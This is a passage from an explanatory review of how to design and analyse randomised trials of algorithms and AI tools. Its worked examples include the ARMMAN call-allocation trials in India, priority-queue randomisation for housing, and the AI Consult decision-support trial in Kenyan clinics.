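Accounting for the permitted swaps reverses the algorithm's apparent effect. The algorithm arm has two successes and the control arm has three, so the algorithm seems to have reduced successes by one. The six people whom researchers can swap have four successes between them, or two-thirds each on average. Giving each of the six this average produces the same answer as working through every permitted swap. The algorithm arm then has 1 + 2 = 3 successes and the control arm has 0 + 2 = 2, so the algorithm appears to have added one.

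Mate and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased and never has higher variance than a comparison of whole arms. Like the subgroup estimator, it assumes that a person's outcome depends only on what that person receives.

They tested it in simulations based on the records of tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, with 1,000 simulated patients per arm. It reduced the error by up to about 70%. Ordinary comparisons would have needed between two and 13 separate trials to match its precision. The gain was largest when services were scarce, because more people then got nothing under either policy. When two arms ran the same policy for ten rounds, matching its precision took 13 trials if the budget covered 3% of patients per round and five if the budget covered 25%.

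The researchers also tried inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to people whose allocation would have been more likely under the policy being assessed. With one round and a 3% budget, this was even more precise than swapping, but with a 25% budget it was less precise than comparing whole arms. They could not use it with several rounds.

Assignment permutation can bring an estimate closer to the truth on average. But as Boehmer and colleagues note, it gives a single estimate with no confidence interval, so it cannot show whether the effect in a particular trial could be due to chance.

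### Calls to mothers in India

Researchers have applied these methods to mMitra, a programme run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. The programme sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them and solve problems, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

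*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm that chooses whom to call. The algorithm counts a woman as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It uses her age, education, income and similar facts to estimate her chance of being engaged the following week with and without a call. For example, a woman who has stopped listening might have a 10% chance of starting again without a call and a 40% chance with one. She would usually rank above a woman whose chance would rise only from 60% to 65%.

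The ranking uses a number called the Whittle index, which also takes later weeks into account. Suppose the planner received a small reward each time staff did not call a particular woman. Her index is the smallest reward that would make calling and not calling equally attractive. A higher index means a call is worth more, so staff call the women with the highest indices. Researchers call this framework a "restless" bandit because people's behaviour changes whether or not anyone calls them.

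#### The algorithm against a simple list

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, randomly divided 23,003 women into three arms. All the women received the automated messages and could ask for a call. Health workers made no further calls in the first arm, called women selected by the algorithm in the second, and called women in order of enrolment in the third. In each of the last two arms, they made an average of 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach about 20% of the women in that arm. The health workers did not know which arm a woman was in.

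The outcome was the number of engagement drops. The researchers compared the number of engaged women each week with the number at the start and added up the shortfalls. The arm without extra calls had 1,944 drops.

| Comparison | Reduction in engagement drops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm against no extra calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Enrolment order against no extra calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Algorithm against enrolment order | 28.3% | 0.098 |

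The top row is reasonable evidence that calls help when the algorithm chooses who gets them. The evidence that the algorithm chooses better than a simple list is weaker. Mate and colleagues call that difference significant, but only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. The algorithm clearly beat no calls and the list did not, but this doesn't show that the algorithm is better than the list, because two results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance when the difference between them is due to chance.

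The researchers also report that 31.2% of the disengaged women whom staff called in the first week under the algorithm were engaged by week seven, compared with 13.7% under the list. This doesn't show that calls worked better under the algorithm, because the two policies picked different women, and those the algorithm picked might have been more likely to start listening again even without a call.

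In Mate and colleagues' original analysis, the algorithm prevented 622 drops, or about 0.4 weeks of lost engagement per call. When they later reanalysed the trial by swapping people between arms, their estimate rose to 815. They take this as a sign that the original figure was too low. That is plausible, since the new method has a smaller error on average, but without a confidence interval readers can't judge how much weight to give the increase.

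#### One algorithm against another

In the next trial, Verma and colleagues assigned 9,000 women to three arms of 3,000. One arm received no calls. In each of the other two, a different version of the algorithm allocated 300 calls a week for six weeks. The prediction-first version trained a model to predict the women's behaviour as accurately as possible, then ranked the women. The decision-focused version trained the model to make predictions that led to the most effective calls, as estimated from past data.

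Compared with no calls, engagement drops were 31% lower with the decision-focused version and 10% lower with the prediction-first version. No arm called women in order of enrolment, so the trial does not show whether either version was better than that simpler method.

In each calling arm, 1,800 of the 3,000 women were due a call. Boehmer and colleagues say the share was this large because the base estimator has very little power when only a few people get the service. But calling more women lowers the average benefit per call, because a good policy starts with the women who gain most. With the subgroup estimator, a trial could make far fewer calls and still detect an effect.

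Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the trial over the original ten weeks. Both estimators gave confidence intervals that included zero for the prediction-first version, and the lower end of the interval for the decision-focused version was close to zero. Much of the gap between 31% and 10% may therefore be due to chance.

They then compared only the women due a call in the first few weeks with the women in the control arm whom the algorithm would have selected in the same weeks, a comparison the base estimator could not have made. The decision-focused version clearly benefited women selected in the first week, the first two weeks and so on up to the first five. The prediction-first version also had a significant effect on women selected early, but only after adjustment for the women's characteristics.

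The reanalysis does not prove that the algorithm selected the right women first. The outcome was the number of weeks of engagement in a fixed ten-week period, so a woman called in week one had about five more weeks to show a benefit than one called in week six. The researchers also tried several groups, adjustments and follow-up periods after the trial, which gave them more chances to find a significant result. When they extended the follow-up to 25 weeks, some of the effects they could establish were up to 50% larger, which suggests the benefit lasted.

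#### Building the subgroup comparison into a trial

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, planned from the start to compare subgroups. They divided 34,453 women into two arms and ran the decision-focused algorithm on both every week. It selected 4,495 women in each arm, but staff called only those in the intervention arm. Average listening time rose by 3.6% among the selected women in that arm and fell by 8.5% among those in the control arm.

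Listening is only a proxy for health, so ARMMAN also surveyed women after they gave birth. In two of the three groups that enrolled, 30.6% of women in the intervention arm were still taking calcium, against 24.4% in the control arm (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). More women in the intervention arm also gave an answer scored as correct when asked their baby's birth weight (83.6% against 76.6%, p = 0.008), but any weight of 2.5 or more was scored as correct, so the difference could reflect heavier babies rather than better knowledge.

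These results are weaker evidence than a comparison of two randomised groups normally provides. Of the 4,495 women selected for a call, 3,469 answered, and the researchers surveyed only women who had answered, but the control list still included women who would not have answered. Women who answer a health worker's call may be more likely to take supplements even if the call has no effect.

The researchers matched women in the two arms who had similar Whittle indices, but this removes the bias only if the index captures whatever makes a woman answer the phone. An intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone selected for a call, would have kept the two arms comparable, though the researchers criticise an earlier study for using it. Since 77% of the women answered, this approach would have shrunk the estimate by about a quarter, and dividing by 0.77 would have corrected for that.

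The survey also had more than 20 questions, so chance alone would probably produce about one p-value below 0.05, and the researchers found two. They found no significant difference in the third group to enrol. They suggest that these women already listened more, which may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Randomising places in a queue

The mMitra trials estimate the effect of a call on women the algorithm selects. They provide little evidence about the effect on women it would never select, so they cannot show whether a very different policy would do better. To find out, researchers need to give the service to some people with low priority and withhold it from some with high priority.

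*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this in programmes with waiting lists, such as public housing. These programmes often sort applicants into queues by need. Each new place goes to whoever has waited longest in the highest-priority queue that still has people in it. Lee and colleagues would keep this order but randomise which queue an applicant joins, giving people in greater need better odds of a high-priority queue.

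Suppose there are three queues of equal size and places for half of all applicants. Everyone in the top queue and half of those in the middle queue get a place, but nobody in the bottom queue does. An applicant with a 60% chance of joining the top queue, 30% the middle and 10% the bottom has a 75% chance of a place (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0).

People in greater need lose out if they draw a lower queue. Suppose 100 applicants have high need, 100 have lower need, and there are 100 places and two equal queues. The table shows how many people in each group get a place. It also gives the variance of the estimated benefit compared with an even lottery, assuming that outcomes are equally variable in both groups and the service helps everyone equally.

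| Chance that a high-need applicant joins the top queue | High-need people with a place | Lower-need people with a place | Variance compared with even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | No estimate possible |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | The same |

At 80%, 20 people in high need lose a place they would otherwise have had, compared with 50 in an even lottery, but the programme needs about 1.6 times as many applicants to match the lottery's precision. Whether it is fair to let chance displace anyone in high need is a separate question. Lee and colleagues' method lets a programme set a minimum for how well places must match need, then finds the odds that give the most precise estimate while meeting that minimum.

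Randomising the queue does not fully randomise who gets a housing place, because that also depends on when people apply. If more people apply during a recession, they may face longer queues and have worse prospects. Comparing people with and without a place would then mix the effect of housing with the effect of the recession.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing people by the queue they drew. With two queues and similar applicants, they divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share who got a place. METR could similarly divide the difference in task time by the difference in AI use. The result applies only to people whose place depended on their queue, and it is usually less precise than a direct comparison.

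Lee and colleagues tested their designs on the records of 2,317 people eligible for housing in a large US county. They simulated the outcomes and assumed that housing had the same effect on everyone. The test therefore measures how the method performs under those conditions and cannot establish whether housing prevents homelessness. The method also treats someone who gets a home after a year of waiting the same as someone who gets one at once, so it would miss any harm from the longer wait that comes with drawing a lower-priority queue.

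A programme may need less of this randomisation if its only goal is to choose a good policy. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, compare two goals for a population divided into M groups. Estimating the effect in every group to within ε takes a number of participants proportional to M/ε². Finding an allocation that achieves at least 1 − ε of the greatest possible benefit typically takes a number proportional to M/ε. If ε is 0.05, M/ε² is 20 times M/ε, although the actual ratio of participants also depends on constants that the formulas leave out.

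This is because a rough estimate is enough to identify groups that benefit far more or far less than the cut-off. Groups close to the cut-off are hard to tell apart, but confusing them does little harm. If a service raises success by 11 points in one group and 10 in another, choosing the wrong group loses only one point. The saving is smaller if many groups lie a moderate distance from the cut-off, where mistakes are both common and harmful.

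Casacuberta and Hardt used small samples from five real trials to find near-optimal allocations, treating the estimates from each full trial as the truth. A county could use rough estimates from a small sample to decide which groups should get housing first, but it would need a more precise estimate to decide whether the housing programme is worth its cost.

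## How large must the trial be, and what must be settled in advance?

A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect. Before the trial, researchers calculate how many they need from a significance level, a power and an effect size. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false positive if the algorithm has no effect. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists. *Phase III Precision Medicine Clinical Trial Designs* (Polley, Korn and Freidlin, 2019) reports that large cancer trials usually aim for 80% to 90% power. The effect size should be the smallest one that would justify using the algorithm, not the one its developers hope for.

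For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, 80% power at 5% significance requires this many people in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who have the outcome in the two arms. A result is significant at 5% if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss this threshold by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of trials would reach the threshold.

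Suppose 2.0% of a clinic's patients have an emergency admission each month. To detect a fall to 1.5%, researchers need about 10,800 people per arm, or 14,400 for 90% power. To detect a fall to 1.8%, they need about 73,000 per arm. A cluster trial needs more people, because researchers must multiply these numbers by the design effect.

A trial that is too small will probably miss a real effect, and will overestimate any effect it does find. With 1,000 people per arm, the trial has only a 13% chance of detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The observed difference must be at least 1.15 percentage points to be significant, so any significant benefit it observes will be more than twice the true one.

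Many trials of AI are small. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 medical trials and found a median of 100 participants. With 50 people in each of two arms, a trial has 80% power only if the AI cuts the rate of a bad outcome from 50% to about 24% or lower. For a continuous measure, such as an anxiety score, the effect must be more than half a standard deviation.

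### When the algorithm seldom changes a decision

An algorithm often recommends what staff would have done anyway, which dilutes its average effect. If it changes one decision in five, the average effect is a fifth of the effect on the changed cases. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the trial needs about 25 times as many people as it would if the algorithm changed every decision.

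If researchers can identify the changed cases in both arms, they can compare only those. The number of changed cases must then match the original sample size, so they must recruit five times as many people. The table is based on admissions falling from 2.0% to 1.5% when a decision changes and staying at 2.0% otherwise.

| Situation | People per arm |
|---|---|
| The algorithm changes every decision | 10,800 |
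| It changes one in five, and researchers can identify the changed cases | 54,000 |
| It changes one in five, and researchers cannot identify them | 300,000 |

(The last figure is nearer 28 times the first, because an outcome with a rate of 1.9% varies a little more than one with a rate of 1.5%.)

When one piece of software replaces another, researchers can find the changed cases by running both versions on every case and showing people only one. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, describe this for a shop's website, where a model chooses the order of each product's pictures. The researchers assign products at random to the old or the new model, and the other model ranks the same pictures in the background. They then fit

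Y = β₀ + β₁r + β₂Tr

where Y is customers' average response to a product, T is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, and r is the share of visits on which the models disagree. The effect on a changed visit is β₂, and multiplying it by the average of r gives the effect across all visits. The β₁ term is there because products on which the models disagree may differ from others even under the old model.

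Running two models on billions of visits takes a lot of computation, so Das and colleagues at Amazon estimated r from a random sample of visits. Sampling introduces some bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. In a real experiment, the method cut the standard error by 36% with no detectable bias. Without it, Amazon would have needed about two and a half times as much data for the same precision.

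Researchers have to identify the changed cases in the same way in both arms. *Zero to Hero* (2021) discusses online experiments in which researchers can identify the people in the treatment arm who met the new feature, but not the people in the control arm who would have met it. They can still divide the overall effect by the share of people in the treatment arm who met the feature, but this enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the result is no more statistically significant.

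In trials of decision support, researchers can usually identify which patients would trigger an alert, but not which alerts would change a decision. The kidney alert trial used silent alerts to identify the control patients who would have had a pop-up. The researchers still could not tell which pop-ups changed a clinician's mind. If only one in five did, the average effect among patients with alerts was diluted by those whose pop-ups made no difference.

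Leaving out unchanged cases can also hide effects that appear later. A user who gets a bad recommendation on Monday may stay away on Tuesday. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) therefore recommends counting all of a user's activity after they first encounter the change, including activity on days when the two versions would have been the same.

Cancer researchers know the dilution problem from biomarker-strategy trials. In one arm, patients get a new drug if a laboratory test is positive and the standard treatment if it is negative. In the other arm, everyone usually gets the standard treatment, so patients with a negative test get the same treatment in both arms. Kunz, Jaki and Stallard (2018) report in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker-strategy design* that this overlap is the main criticism of the design.

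They also explain how a worthless test can appear to work. Suppose a drug raises recovery from 50% to 60% in all patients, and the test in effect picks half of them at random to receive it. Recovery is then 55% in the arm with the test and 50% in the arm where nobody gets the drug. Kunz and colleagues propose giving the drug to the same share of patients in the other arm, chosen at random. An algorithm that merely prompts staff to provide more of a helpful service could look effective for the same reason, and the same remedy would work.

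Another option is to recruit only patients with a positive test, as Polley and colleagues recommend when there is strong evidence that the drug helps nobody else. The trial can then be much smaller, although researchers may have to screen many people to find enough patients. One melanoma trial screened 2,107 people to enrol 675. Similarly, a hospital could randomise only the cases in which an algorithm disagrees with a doctor's first opinion. It would then learn nothing about the algorithm's effect on the other cases, where agreement might still make doctors faster or overconfident.

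### Using what is known before the trial

Some people would do better than others whichever arm they were in, and this variation makes an algorithm's effect harder to detect. Researchers can remove part of it by adjusting for covariates, which are facts recorded before random assignment, such as age or previous admissions. The simplest method is to fit a line that predicts the outcome from the arm and the covariates. If the covariates explain 30% of the variation in outcomes, 700 people give about the same precision as 1,000 would without adjustment.

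The gain is usually smaller than that. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 health trials with 29,094 participants. Across 574 comparisons, adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. A 4.6% reduction would lower the number of people needed per arm from 10,800 to about 10,300, so adjustment is worth doing but will not make up for a sample that is much too small.

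Simple methods did at least as well as complicated ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, a linear model with a few standard covariates, such as age, sex and the outcome's value before the trial, achieved a median reduction of 10.6%. Machine-learning methods were no more precise, and one of them failed to produce a result in 8% to 12% of yes-or-no comparisons. All the trials randomised individuals and shared their data publicly, so the gains may differ in cluster trials or on online platforms.

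In a trial of a risk model, the model's own score is an obvious covariate, as long as the software calculates it for both arms before anyone acts on it. Researchers should not adjust for anything the algorithm could have changed. If the algorithm prevents admissions by prompting more blood tests, comparing patients who had the same number of tests would hide the benefit.

Researchers should also choose the covariates in advance. Shao and colleagues found that adjusting for all available covariates with a linear model made the result for a continuous outcome significant 17% of the time and removed significance 4% of the time. Researchers who tried several sets of covariates could therefore pick the one that gave the answer they wanted.

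### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration prevents this by making researchers publish the protocol and analysis plan before they collect data. Wilder and Zhou point out that many journals require it for field experiments but machine learning conferences do not. They propose that conferences require authors to declare whether they preregistered. Unplanned analyses can still be valuable, but readers need to know which analyses were unplanned.

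A plan helps only if it is specific. The plan for the Colorado child protection trial, for example, did not specify how to build the index of hospital visits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines proposed in May 2026, recommends specifying a single main outcome, or a combination with weights fixed beforehand. It also recommends specifying the smallest effect that would matter in practice, the rules for excluding participants and the conditions for stopping early.

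A trial needs a stopping rule because each extra check of the data raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose an algorithm has no effect. If researchers test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly report an effect in about 14% of trials. Testing many outcomes causes the same problem. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 40%.

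One solution is to divide the significance level among the tests. With ten outcomes, each would have to be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. Another solution is to fix the order of the tests and run the second only if the first is significant. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level, but a bad order can waste the trial. Polley and colleagues describe a breast cancer trial in which researchers tested survival among all patients first. The result was not significant, so they could not formally test the subgroup in which they had more reason to expect a benefit.

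### Who benefits more?

An algorithm can help people on average and still harm some of them, but finding out who benefits more takes far more data than estimating the average effect. Suppose half the participants are women and half are men. The estimate for each group uses half the data, so its variance is twice that of the overall estimate. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, or four times that of the overall estimate. A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect as it needs to detect the average effect itself. If the difference is half as large, it needs 16 times as many.

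The multiplier is larger when the groups are unequal in size. If a group makes up a share s of participants, the multiplier is 1/[s(1 − s)], which is 4 for a half and 11 for a tenth. It is about 29 for Black children in the Colorado trial, who made up less than 4% of the total.

Researchers often test for an effect in each group separately, but this can suggest a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose an algorithm helps women and men equally, and the trial has 80% power for the overall effect. The power within each sex is only about 51%, so in half of such trials the effect will be significant in one sex and not in the other. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing the difference between the groups directly.

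Researchers who search through many subgroups will usually find an apparent effect in at least one by chance. Suppose an algorithm does nothing, 20% of patients in both arms recover, and researchers divide the patients into 20 subgroups with 500 people per arm in each. On average, the subgroup with the best result will show a gain of 4.7 percentage points. There is a 40% chance that at least one subgroup will show a significant benefit and the same chance that at least one will show a significant harm, and researchers could easily invent a plausible explanation for either.

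Ko and colleagues compared many kinds of trial on many reporting items in their review, so some differences could have arisen by chance. Trials of OpenAI's GPT models seemed less likely than others to explain how the AI fitted into the trial setting (p = 0.01). But the q-value, which estimates what share of findings at least this strong would be false, was 0.17, so the researchers did not treat the difference as established.

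Wilder and Zhou recommend preregistering either the subgroups or the procedure for finding them. A search can still produce a useful hypothesis, but researchers need new data to test it.

### What authors must report

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on AI to the usual requirements for a trial report. SPIRIT-AI, its companion guideline for protocols, asks researchers to state in advance what the system is for, what data it will receive, how they will handle updates to the model and how people will interact with it.

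Compliance is poor for many of the details another team would need to repeat the trial. Ko and colleagues assessed 74 reports, almost all of them on trials of large language models. The table gives their results for some of the 14 items.

| What CONSORT-AI asks for | Reports that fully complied |
|---|---|
| The AI's intended use, in the title or abstract | 98.6% |
| What the AI produces | 94.6% |
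| How its output affected decisions or care | 51.5% |
| Whether others can get access to the AI or its code | 41.9% |
| An analysis of its errors, or a reason for not doing one | 36.5% |
| Which version the researchers used | 23.0% |
| How they obtained and selected the input data | 12.2% |
| How they handled poor or missing input data | 0% |

The scoring was strict. To comply on the version, for example, authors had to name it and say whether it changed during the trial, so more than 23% may have named it. That strictness may partly explain why *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found a median compliance of 90%. But even with more lenient scoring, compliance on poor input data rose only to 5%. Plana and colleagues had already found the same gap in 38 of the 41 trials they reviewed.

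Some items also fit language models badly. CONSORT-AI was designed for data such as scans, which researchers can check for quality, whereas a chatbot's input is whatever the user types. No item covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and only 27% of the reports included it. Ko and colleagues therefore want new items for generative AI as well as better compliance with the existing ones.

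Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. These nine fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the other 65. The guideline may have helped, or careful authors may be more likely to cite it. Journals could test which explanation is right by requiring the guideline, but only three of the 52 journals in the *Concordance* review endorsed or required it.

### A stricter threshold

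Besides covering reporting, the 33 guidelines replace the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 with p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

The case for a stricter threshold depends on how often new algorithms work. Suppose one in ten has the effect researchers are looking for, and they run 1,000 trials with 80% power. At the 5% level, they will detect 80 real effects and get 45 false positives, so 36% of the significant results will be wrong. At the 0.5% level, they will get four or five false positives, about 5% of the significant results.

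The stricter threshold requires a larger trial or reduces power. Keeping 80% power to detect the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 18,300 people per arm instead of 10,800. With 10,800, power drops to 50%. Where past studies offer no guide, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the stricter threshold, that takes between 330 and 590 people in total, several times the median sample size in Ko and colleagues' review.

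A threshold of 0.005 seems reasonable for a surprising claim of benefit from a small trial. It would be a bad rule for harm, because a hospital should not wait for such strong evidence before investigating extra deaths. The guidelines advise researchers to report exact p-values and confidence intervals and to treat evidence as a matter of degree, which is useful whatever the threshold. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that some teams will find them demanding.

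### Describing behaviour instead of testing a hypothesis

Some researchers think statistical power is the wrong goal for certain studies. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with no laboratory experience to carry out a routine procedure. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Four people in the first group and three in the second completed the task within two attempts. Almost nothing can be concluded from this difference about the size of any effect.

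The researchers learned more by watching the volunteers. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The version in the main study gave such long answers that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense in studies of this kind, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people make mistakes and how people respond to those mistakes.

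This is a good argument for observing people closely in a pilot, but a less convincing one against testing. Differences between people make an estimate noisier, but random assignment keeps them from biasing it, and a larger sample reduces the noise. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system also needs to know whether patients do better with it, which a description of how doctors use it cannot establish. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting both kinds of evidence in the same trial.

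Descriptive studies need enough people too, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge. If one user in 100 makes a dangerous mistake, researchers who watch ten users have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need to watch about 300 users for a 95% chance.

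## Which outcomes show that people were helped or harmed?

The size of a trial depends on the outcome researchers choose to measure, and the outcomes that are easiest to measure are often only weakly related to people's welfare. For example, an algorithm can help a clinician write better notes without helping patients recover faster, and a person can enjoy talking to a chatbot but feel lonelier a month later.

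An algorithm usually affects a person's welfare in four steps: staff use it, it changes how they work, they make a different decision, and that decision leaves someone better or worse off. Process outcomes, such as the quality of a clinical note, measure how staff did the work, while welfare outcomes, such as pain, illness or death, measure what happened to the person. Researchers who measure an earlier step in place of welfare are using a proxy outcome.

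Effects tend to shrink at each step between the software's output and the patient's health. Suppose software gives a warning at 40 of every 100 visits, and clinicians change their plan after half of the warnings. A quarter of those 20 changes correct a real mistake, and one in 20 of those mistakes would have harmed the patient. The software corrects five plans per 100 visits, which expert readers could easily detect, but it prevents harm in one visit in 400.

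### When an earlier link is enough

Suppose a reminder raises the share of patients who get a vaccine from 60% to 70%, and earlier trials have shown that the vaccine prevents one hospital admission for every 200 people who receive it. If 1% of patients would otherwise go to hospital, the reminder lowers that figure to 0.95%. A trial needs about 350 people per arm to detect the rise in vaccination and about 600,000 to detect the fall in admissions. Counting vaccinations is the sensible choice, because earlier trials have already shown that the vaccine prevents admissions.

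The vaccination rate would be a worse choice of outcome if the reminder also affected patients in other ways, for example by taking up time that clinicians would have spent on an examination. Vaccinations must also be recorded equally completely in both arms. If the software led clinicians to record vaccinations they used to leave out of the notes, the recorded rate would rise even if nobody received an extra dose.

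Even if the earlier link correlates with welfare, improving it may not improve welfare. Careful clinicians may write fuller notes and also treat patients better, so patients with fuller notes would tend to do well. Software that prompts a careless clinician to write more could improve the note without changing the treatment.

### When the algorithm changes what staff record

Many algorithms lead staff to look harder for a problem and so to find more of it. For example, software could double the number of diabetes tests, but the extra diagnoses might make no difference to anyone's health.

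| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a diagnosis | 40 | 70 |
| Complications among patients with a diagnosis | 12 (30%) | 14 (20%) |
| Complications among all patients | 15 | 15 |

A researcher who counted diagnoses as illness would conclude that the software caused diabetes. A researcher who compared only diagnosed patients would conclude that it prevented complications, because most of the extra diagnoses are mild cases, which lower the complication rate. Only the last row compares the arms fairly, since it covers everyone in each arm and doesn't depend on who was tested.

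Researchers can avoid biased comparisons by measuring the outcome in the same way in both arms and having it recorded by people who do not know which arm a participant is in. Hospital records met these conditions fairly well in the Colorado child protection trial. The agency's records of maltreatment would have been a poor outcome measure, because investigators find more maltreatment where they look for it.

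### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured every step in the chain. Their trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the officer typed, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

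The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without AI. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which arm a patient was in.

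The table gives results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with AI Consult. All the ratios are adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers.

| Link | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Comprehensive note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
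| Decision | Appropriate diagnosis in the note | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Decision | Appropriate treatment plan in the note | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Decision | Correct antibiotic use for patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Welfare | Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Welfare | Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel clearly preferred the notes and plans written with AI Consult. The researchers also checked particular decisions, including prescriptions for malaria and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, and found no clear improvement in any of them. Some of these groups were small; for example, only 315 patients had a fever high enough to be included in the antibiotic comparison.

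Part of the effect was lost at the first step, because officers often did not fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

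#### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio from these counts alone is 1.08, which is slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77, which favours the tool. For the same trial, NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

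Both results can be correct if, for example, the tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each of two clinics, but most patients in the AI arm come from the clinic with harder cases.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Easier cases | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |

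The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. The AI arm had 1,088 patients and the control arm 401 at the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 329 and 24 at Kawangware, and 90 and 585 at Pipeline. With only about six officers per clinic, random assignment can easily put most of one clinic's officers in the same arm.

If AI Consult really reduced the odds of failure by 23%, a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that patients in the AI arm would have had a failure rate of about 2.8% without it, compared with 2.0% in the control arm. The eight clinics with a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm supplied 70% of patients in the AI arm and 32% in the control arm. For this imbalance in the mix of clinics to account for the whole reversal, the failure rate without AI would have to be about 3.4% in those eight clinics and 1.3% in the other eight.

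The gap is large, but it is possible because the clinics serve different neighbourhoods. Adjusting for officers may explain some of the reversal. The adjustment stops one officer with many patients and many failures from dominating an arm, whereas the raw count weights every patient equally.

The adjusted result is the better one to rely on because it follows the planned method and accounts for a known imbalance. It still does not establish a benefit, because the researchers put the likely effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Their estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence of a benefit. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have prevented much of the doubt.

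#### Patients dropped after assignment

The researchers included 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented in their main analysis. They first dropped 889 patients: 570 who had seen an officer who was not in the trial, 306 who had seen officers from both arms, and 13 whom they could not match to a medical record. They later dropped 254 patients who had seen two officers from the same arm. They also lost contact with 90 patients, and another 11 withdrew.

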